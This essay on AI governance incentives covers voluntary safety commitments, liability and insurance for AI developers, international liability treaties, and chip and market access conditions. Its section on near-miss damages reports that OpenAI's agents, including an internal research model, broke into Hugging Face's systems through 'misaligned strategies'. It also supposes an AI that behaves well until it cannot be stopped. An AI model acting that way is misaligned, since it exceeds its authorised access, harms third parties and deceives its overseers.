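A second difficulty is that the fee may exceed everything the labs gain if the catastrophe is severe. Sharing resources speeds up both labs, so Kapelko sets the fee to cover the extra danger. Suppose the safety learning rate is 0.1 a year, deployment is ten years away and the labs' values grow by 30 per cent a year. By Kapelko's formula, no pair of labs would pay the full fee if the catastrophe cost more than about eight times the value of one lab. More productive deals wouldn't help, because they increase the danger in proportion to the gains. A low fee could attract members,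 but it wouldn't cover the harm. Kapelko also assumes that labs rarely make such deals now because they are hard to arrange, so the matchmaker would cause much of the acceleration it charged for.

Kapelko focuses on a different weakness: alignment research can also make AI more capable. Past a certain point, arranging more deals can't make safety outpace capabilities. The matchmaker would therefore fund only projects with a weak measured link to general capability, but Kapelko admits that some kinds of research have no accepted test for that link. Government AI programmes could also ignore the matchmaker.

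### Punishing everyone, or only those who broke a promise

Another voluntary approach is to let developers choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compared this with sanctioning every unsafe developer. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower, while unsafe development risks a disaster that destroys the gains of the developer responsible. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

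| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers together | What developers choose without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At the first boundary, the extra speed exactly makes up for the risk. Developing 1.5 times as fast with a two-thirds chance of keeping the gains yields the same on average as developing safely.

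Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy the most successful strategies. In their model, sanctions slow down the developers they target. When sanctions on all unsafe development are effective and take few resources to impose, they make developers safer in the middle range of risk but lower welfare in the bottom range, where risk-taking would have left developers better off. When sanctions are less efficient, a lot of unsafe development remains in the middle range. A regulator could try to impose sanctions only where they help, but it would have to know the risk in advance.

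Under the voluntary system, two developers can promise each other to be safe, and only a developer that breaks its promise faces a sanction. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to promise and keep taking risks. In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to promise safety, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it. Developers following this strategy are unsafe towards anyone who refuses to promise, so refusing doesn't let a developer exploit their caution. An agreement that takes effect only when both sides sign works the same way. The voluntary system does worse when sanctions are too weak, because some developers then promise safety and cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanctions instead of the other developer.

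The case for letting developers refuse assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, which may be roughly true of a failed product but not of a catastrophe that strikes everyone. In a catastrophe, a developer that openly refused to promise would still endanger those that promised. A risk that suits developers could also be terrible for the public, whose losses the model leaves out. The model's treatment of rivals in pairs is also unrealistic, since a developer can't train the same AI system carefully for one rival and carelessly for another. Han and colleagues left commitments among larger groups to future work.

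### What happens when people play?

These models assume that players pursue their own payoffs consistently or copy those who do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests frontier language models in a race game with the same payoffs as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, the experiment described earlier. In each round, a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and whoever is ahead after a number of rounds unknown to the players wins 100. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. Simulations with language models may therefore be a poor guide to how executives would behave.

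In this game, as in Han and colleagues' model, only the player who takes a risk bears it, so the game can't test Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing. An experiment could test this by making one player's disaster wipe out both players' winnings and varying how much they stand to lose. If Tan is right, larger losses wouldn't make people more careful.

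## Can liability make developers take enough care?

Under Tan's deposit scheme, a developer that deployed a dangerous system would lose money. Courts already impose a similar loss after an accident when they order a company to compensate the people it harmed. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and nobody has to tell it how. It can test for longer, tighten its security or delay a release, whichever reduces the danger most cheaply.

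### Strict liability and negligence

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to some activities because they are uncommon and can endanger others even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

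Suppose a developer's new model might cause an accident that would cost other people $1 billion. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Standard | 20 | 4% | 40 | 60 |
| Extensive | 50 | 2% | 20 | 70 |

Standard precautions are best for society because they have the lowest total cost. A strictly liable developer bears the total cost of whatever it chooses, so it also chooses standard precautions. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court considers standard precautions reasonable. The developer then pays 20 if it takes them and expects to lose 100 if it takes no precautions.

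But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the model. Suppose the model would earn 50 before these costs. Under negligence, the developer takes standard precautions, keeps 30 and releases the model, although other people face an expected harm of 40. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that harm and would expect to lose 10, so it doesn't release the model. This is the main reason to prefer strict liability for a technology that remains dangerous even when developers are careful.

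Negligence also depends on what a court can find out. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, criticizes current American law for requiring provable negligence. A victim might be able to prove that a developer skipped a test that all its rivals run, but it would be much harder to prove that the developer should have spent another six months studying how its model makes decisions. Strict liability therefore encourages any precaution that works, including those a court wouldn't know to ask about in a negligence case.

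### When is liability better than regulation?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies know more than officials, and regulation works better when companies could escape paying.

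Developers know more about their models than any government agency does, which favours liability. But how much care liability induces depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. If a developer thinks the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 when it is one in 100, it will give the damages a tenth of the weight it should. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that overconfidence will be common among AI companies because the industry is young and full of startups.

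A developer's ability to pay for harm depends on the size of the harm. A large developer can compensate a customer for faulty software, but no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

Many victims would also never sue. Someone defrauded by an AI-written email, for example, can rarely find out which model wrote it. According to the same work on insurance, courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for harm that emerges from many AI agents interacting, because it is hard to establish which agent caused it. Contracts can also shift liability away from developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, complains that frontier developers use them to pass it to smaller companies with little ability to test the models.

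Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only when someone has been harmed, whereas inspectors must check careful companies too. But lawsuits are expensive and there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, so this advantage is probably small for AI.

Liability therefore looks adequate for many everyday harms but inadequate for catastrophes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because officials don't know how risky each company is, and liability falls short because companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay. A minimum standard restrains developers that would otherwise take too many risks because bankruptcy limits what they would pay, and liability gives the most dangerous developers a reason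 to do more than the minimum.

### What if the harm exceeds the developer's assets?

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. It could halve this chance by spending $250 million on safety work. The work would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion, so it is worth doing. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the work would reduce its own expected loss by only 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the work costs. It would need assets of more than $25 billion to find the work worthwhile.

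Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for the harm it causes, so liability doesn't fully deter it. Being judgment-proof also affects which dangers it tries to prevent. A $10 billion accident and a $1 trillion accident would both cost it everything, so it would rather remove a 2 per cent chance of the first than a 1 per cent chance of the second.

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance. Suppose the law requires this developer to have $20 billion of cover. If the insurer can verify the safety work, it can reduce the premium by 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. The work also saves the developer $100 million by protecting its own assets, so the total saving is $300 million and the developer does the work. If the insurer can't verify the work, the premium stays the same and the developer doesn't do it.

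Insurance can also make companies less careful. A developer rich enough to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it once an insurer will pay instead. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each loss, and charging riskier ones more.

Twenty billion dollars is also roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Its author, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are not judgment-proof at that level, because each has net assets of hundreds of billions. That is true, but the $20 billion is based on what insurers can cover rather than how much harm AI could do. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

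Trout thinks insurers could still make the largest developers safer by correcting their overconfidence and paying for safety research that no single company wants to fund. Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes, preventing a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, and encouraging developers to form a specialized insurer that they own together, like the one nuclear utilities have. For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, the government could charge each developer a premium based on its risk and spend the money on safety.

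### Damages for near-misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so extreme that compensation would be impossible. No court could award damages after human extinction, just as nobody could collect Tan's deposit. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, beyond what is needed to compensate the victim, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The developer would in effect pay in advance for the catastrophes that courts could not compensate.

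Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident, with the same underlying cause, that does $100 million of damage before someone stops the model. If the court would add $20 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the expected punitive damages are 5 per cent of that, or $1 billion. The developer then has the same reason to avoid the catastrophe as if it could be made to pay for the catastrophe itself.

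Recent events suggest what such an accident might look like. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a note by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that OpenAI blamed models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Under Weil's proposal, a court would ask how much worse the same failure could have been and make OpenAI pay for that risk too.

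The $20 billion in the example is as much as the whole insurance market would cover and more than many developers could pay. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's framework as combining strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing as models gained dangerous capabilities. The insurance makes more of the damages collectable, but only up to the amount of coverage insurers will sell.

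American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts usually award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would therefore require a substantial change in the law.

Even with that change, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Experts disagree enormously about such risks, and if the court's estimate is ten times too high or too low, the damages will be too. This is a serious weakness of liability, though regulators face the same problem when they decide how much testing to require.

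A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it could block its agents from the particular websites they have attacked before, but leave their willingness to attack unchanged. This would reduce the punitive damages it expects to pay and remove a useful warning. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A court would then have to understand the causes of the accident fairly well, which even the developer may not.

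Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. If a terrorist releases a virus after asking a chatbot for advice, the victims would need to show that the advice made a difference, and the records that could show this belong to the developer.

The possibility of paying damages affects the developer's behaviour even if it never has to pay them. For this to work, though, a near-miss has to be much more likely than the catastrophe. If both had a 0.1 per cent chance in the example, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil's proposal is therefore best suited to dangers that would probably appear on a small scale first, and least suited to an AI system that behaves well until no one can stop it.

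Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for those risks. This is persuasive for harms that companies can pay for. But for the worst catastrophes, the proposal needs courts to do several things they have never done, so it would be risky to postpone safety rules in the hope that the courts will succeed.

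### Liability between states

States already have treaties on liability for nuclear accidents and oil spills. The main nuclear treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable and protect its suppliers from claims, so victims know whom to sue. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and governments may cap its liability. Under the current version of the Paris Convention, operators are liable for at least €700 million, and a companion treaty uses public money to raise the total available to €1.5 billion.

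An accident can cost far more. Tokyo Electric Power has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the Fukushima accident of 2011, and it needed government support to survive. Japan did not cap its operators' liability, but removing a cap doesn't give a company the money to pay. A liability treaty also doesn't help victims if the responsible state hasn't joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing.

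The tanker treaties deal with participation better. Under the Civil Liability Convention, first agreed in 1969, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for oil pollution up to a cap that depends on the ship's size. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have a certificate of insurance. Member states must require the certificate from every such tanker that uses their ports, including those registered in countries outside the treaty. An owner therefore can't avoid the rule by registering a ship elsewhere unless it also stops using those ports.

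If the damage exceeds the owner's cap, an international fund pays the rest, up to its own limit. Countries can join a further fund that raises the total to 750 million IMF special drawing rights (roughly $1 billion). Companies that receive oil by sea finance both funds according to how much they receive, regardless of how safe their tankers are, so the funds are better at compensating victims than at preventing spills.

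A cap makes liability insurable, but it also weakens deterrence, because an owner whose liability is capped at $100 million has the same incentives as one with only $100 million in assets. The United States, which stayed out of the current tanker conventions, partly solved this problem with its Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act normally caps a tanker owner's liability, but the owner can lose the cap if the spill resulted from a violation of a federal rule on safety, construction or operation (van Erp, Faure and colleagues, *The Concept of Smart Mixes for Transboundary Environmental Harm*).

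Suppose an owner's liability is capped at $100 million and a violation creates a 5 per cent chance of a $1 billion spill. The violation would cost the owner $5 million on average if the cap still applied, and $50 million if it didn't. The owner therefore has a strong incentive to follow the rule even if no inspector would notice the violation before a spill, provided that it has enough money or insurance to pay the full $1 billion.

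An AI agreement could copy this by capping liability only for developers that follow specified practices, such as having an outside audit. The cap would make insurance easier to buy, and developers that cheated would risk losing the cap. But if a developer that had followed the rules caused a very large accident, the victims would go partly uncompensated.

### Have these rules reduced accidents?

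Large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation. But segregated ballast, double hulls and stricter port inspections were also introduced over those decades, so it is hard to say how much liability contributed. Boyd (2004), in *Global Compensation for Oil Pollution Damages*, considers the Oil Pollution Act's liability for damage to nature an effective deterrent. But the Act also required double hulls, so a fall in American spills doesn't show which provision worked. Serious nuclear accidents have always been too rare to show whether the liability conventions prevented any.

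Better evidence comes from smaller hazards. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When one American state stopped paying for clean-ups through a public programme and left tank owners to buy private insurance, the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Private insurers charged more to cover riskier tanks, which the public programme had not done.

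*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Under the rule, small producers caused less environmental damage but also produced less, and most of their lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. This supports the theory that judgment-proof companies take too little care and that compulsory cover can correct it. It also suggests that a similar rule for AI could favour the largest developers.

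Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are risky. No insurer has comparable claims data on AI catastrophes, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how well insurance would prevent such catastrophes.

### AI insurance and liability law in late 2026

Trout reported at the end of 2025 that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false information and copyright violations. But insurers had begun adding AI exclusions to their contracts. Policies almost certainly already excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payout on any single claim. Developers therefore had little or no cover for the disasters that worry safety researchers most.

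The Trump administration has made liability central to its approach. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Bessent accused the labs of seeking an exemption in return for slowing down. Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown did ask for a waiver, but only for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI, however, had previously backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

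Existing law may not be strong enough for this approach. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that few precedents establish how careful developers must be or who pays when an AI agent causes harm. The developer trains the model but a customer tells it what to do, so each can blame the other. Some developers try to settle who is responsible by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift costs between the two companies, but it doesn't normally stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

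Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers liable:

- The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers and the businesses that deploy their systems liable for harm, and would restrict contracts that limit liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability.
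- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would also combine negligence and strict liability. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, notes that it covers financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
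- The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the same month, is limited to hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

The hacking bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Its criminal penalties could partly overcome the judgment-proof problem, since an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money.

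Other proposals would reduce liability. The U.S. Senate's RISE Act would give developers immunity for some errors when professionals use AI in their work, though not for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would impose a duty of care on AI companies, but Stan reports that it would also override state AI laws. This matters because accident law in the United States is mostly state law.

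In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues that such proof is impossible when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026, but their prospects may improve in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

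The European Union has gone further, though mainly for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier for victims to prove.

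The new directive leaves important gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a hacked company would have to rely on other laws. In most cases, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could protect a developer whose model behaves in a way that no existing test can detect. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Dickinson Wright reports that a research model OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the intrusion at Hugging Face.

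## Can access to markets, chips and computing power secure compliance?

A developer may escape product liability for a model it never sells, but it still needs chips to train the model and customers for its other products. Access conditions let only those who meet a standard sell in a market or buy chips or computing power. A regulator that controls access doesn't have to wait for an accident, as a court does, or collect damages from a company that can't pay them.

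Making access to markets, chips and computing power conditional on meeting a safety standard changes incentives, but the standard itself prescribes conduct. Officials still have to decide which tests a developer must run and who checks the results. The threat of losing access gives developers a strong reason to comply with the standard but does not improve it.

### How much must a developer stand to lose?

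Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit worldwide, and meeting a safety standard would reduce that by $2 billion, mostly because it would release its models later. If a government's market provides 10 per cent of the profit, the developer would lose only $1 billion by leaving that market, which is less than it would lose by complying. It will comply only if the governments that share the standard control access to markets that together provide more than 20 per cent of its profit.

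Compliance might cost the developer $4 billion if careless rivals would win customers elsewhere while it was testing, and the governments would then need more than 40 per cent. Each additional market that imposes the access conditions makes refusal more expensive and leaves the careless rivals with fewer places to sell. The conditions can therefore have a tipping point, like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

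The calculation assumes that the developer releases each model everywhere at once. If it can sell a new model immediately in lax markets while waiting for approval in strict ones, compliance costs it much less. But the standard also protects people less, because a dangerous model released in one country can cause harm in others.

### Four proposals for states

Several proposals apply these ideas to states, which would have to control the developers in their territory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organization that would certify countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty based on audits. The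 Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a coalition that would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and keep outsiders from building it.

| Proposal | What it prescribes | What joining earns | What staying out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Licences for large models, AI companies and large data centres | Trade in AI products, help with inspections | Import bans, and possibly no chips |
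| Chips for Peace | Safety rules for frontier AI, monitoring of large computing providers | Subsidized AI, technical help, possibly cash | No frontier chips or models |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a computing threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Other members' restraint | Nothing specified |
| Superintelligence halt | No work towards superintelligence, monitored chips, limits on research | Supervised computing power, technical help | No chips, import bans, sanctions, possibly sabotage |

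Under the certification proposal, a country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers. Members would refuse to import products that AI from an uncertified country had helped produce. Even a careful developer in an uncertified country would therefore lose its exports to members, which would be unfair but would give it a reason to press its government for better rules.

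International aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, although governments may include such provisions mainly in treaties they already intend to enforce.

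Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification to make the threat of a trade ban more believable. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so it could not avoid enforcing the ban without the others' agreement. But the others would still have to carry out the threat against a large trading partner. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

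Under the proposal, national regulators would do most of the inspection of companies, because international inspectors might learn or leak trade secrets. This makes the proposal easier for leading countries to accept but also makes cheating easier. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies for the sake of national security. An international body would then have to detect that a regulator was deliberately not looking for violations, which is harder than checking whether a country has passed the right law.

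Chips for Peace relies more on rewards. O'Keefe would offer poorer countries subsidized access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, and perhaps cash. The offer would have to compete with technological aid from China, which might come with fewer conditions. The coalition would also have to be able to withdraw these benefits. A country that receives chips or a copy of a model can keep them after leaving the agreement, but a provider can cut off its subscription to a model running in someone else's data centre.

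The coalition has power because the chip industry is unusually concentrated. In 2024, according to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could make the most advanced machines for printing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that hadn't passed international safety checks.

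The Conditional AI Safety Treaty describes conduct in much more detail than incentives. Public AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold, examine models above it during development and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it wasn't, the member state would have to pause the project. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. The threshold itself is uncertain. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

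Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, but include neither in the treaty, so it does nothing to deter free riding. They say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but it gives each country little reason to join except that the other would also be restrained.

The superintelligence proposal has by far the strongest incentives. Members would move their advanced chips into monitored data centres and forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere. They would share supervised computing power with countries that joined and deny chips to those that didn't. A country that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralize its large chip clusters. If any country approached superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware.

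These last measures are no longer access conditions, because a country can avoid a trade restriction by doing without the trade but can't opt out of an attack on its data centres. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers such measures necessary because a single outsider that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could make everyone else's caution useless. But attacking another country could start a war, especially if that country has nuclear weapons, so leaders might not carry out a threat to do so.

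### Europe's market condition

The European Union already sets conditions on AI models' access to its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

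The underlying AI Act prescribes conduct to promote safety and other goals, such as transparency and copyright protection. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

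Restricting access can be a much bigger threat than a fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If it made 20 per cent of its sales in Europe, a year's exclusion would remove €4 billion in sales. But exclusion would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the company's models, so the Commission may be reluctant to use it except in an emergency, which makes the threat less credible than that of a fine.

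Enforcement also depends on what the Commission can detect. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts helps the Commission, which has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). The whistleblower channel may be particularly useful, because employees can report skipped tests that outsiders couldn't detect.

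Conditions on market access are weakest against models that developers use only internally. Officials could still make access for a developer's other products depend on how it handles its internal models, but they would have to know what those models were doing. Chip controls have an advantage here because a developer needs chips whether or not it plans to sell the model.

### America's chip condition

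The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Data centres must therefore find out who owns their customers.

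The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The limit is low enough to obstruct the largest training runs but still allow smaller ones.

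The rule depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would still come under the rule, while an American one could rent the same chips without running any tests. The restriction may reduce some dangers by slowing a military rival, but a Chinese developer cannot regain access by being more careful. It is mainly a tool of rivalry, whereas the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with a non-member that had made the required cuts.

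Another part of the rule is closer to an access condition. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and officials will consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement. These governments can improve their companies' chances of getting chips by policing exports, but not by improving AI safety.

An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, made a similar offer to most of the world. It gave each country outside the most and least trusted groups a default allocation equal to about 50,000 H100 chips, and up to twice as many if its government made satisfactory security commitments (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). The United States never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also recommended attaching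 conditions to American partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power.

A safety agreement could use the same licences and customer checks with a different standard, such as outside testing of large models. The legal basis would need attention, however, because a court could decide that the rule goes further than the law allows. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau behind the rule had previously advised that selling computing power was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to expand its authority.

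### Rewarding safer developers

Governments can also favour careful developers when they buy AI. In the original prisoners' dilemma, each of the two developers gains 2 by going Fast, whatever the other does. Suppose a government plans a purchase that would bring its supplier a profit of 6. If only one developer is careful, the government buys only from that developer. Otherwise, it splits the purchase equally between the two.

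| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 9, 9 | 7, 8 |
| A is Fast | 8, 7 | 6, 6 |

Careful is now better than Fast by 1 in both columns. The earlier contract that produced a stag hunt rewarded the developers only if both were careful, but a purchasing preference also rewards a developer that is careful alone. Switching from Fast to Careful wins a developer only half of the purchase, so for Careful to be better, the profit from the whole purchase must be more than 4, twice the advantage of going Fast. The government was going to buy AI anyway, so the main drawback for it is that the product may be slower or more expensive.

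Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes giving priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data to American developers that lead on safety. Customers who bought certified AI could receive a tax credit of, say, 10 per cent. Foreign developers' products could qualify too. Arbel argues that tax advantages for energy-efficient products led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign what they sold to Americans.

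Rewards are politically easier than penalties, but they have the same measurement problem. Arbel acknowledges that scores on safety tests often rise with a model's general abilities, so a certificate could reward the most capable developer instead of the most careful. A credit for buyers would also make AI cheaper and increase its use, which might offset some of the benefit.

Arbel thinks developers are unlikely to go to great lengths to abuse modest subsidies, because they already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities. But subsidies that aren't worth cheating for may not change how developers behave either. Arbel also notes that American workplaces in a voluntary safety programme have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages. That comparison doesn't show how much the programme helped, because safer workplaces may have been more likely to join.

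### Smuggling, open models and home-grown chips

Every condition on access creates a reason to get around it. Nvidia's advanced B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom despite the American controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. One case isn't enough to tell how common smuggling is. Still, a compliant developer is at a disadvantage if its rivals can get the same chips illegally, and it may question why it should comply.

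Pressuring countries where evasion takes place may help. The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It isn't clear whether American pressure caused this, but disclosure would make diverted shipments easier to find.

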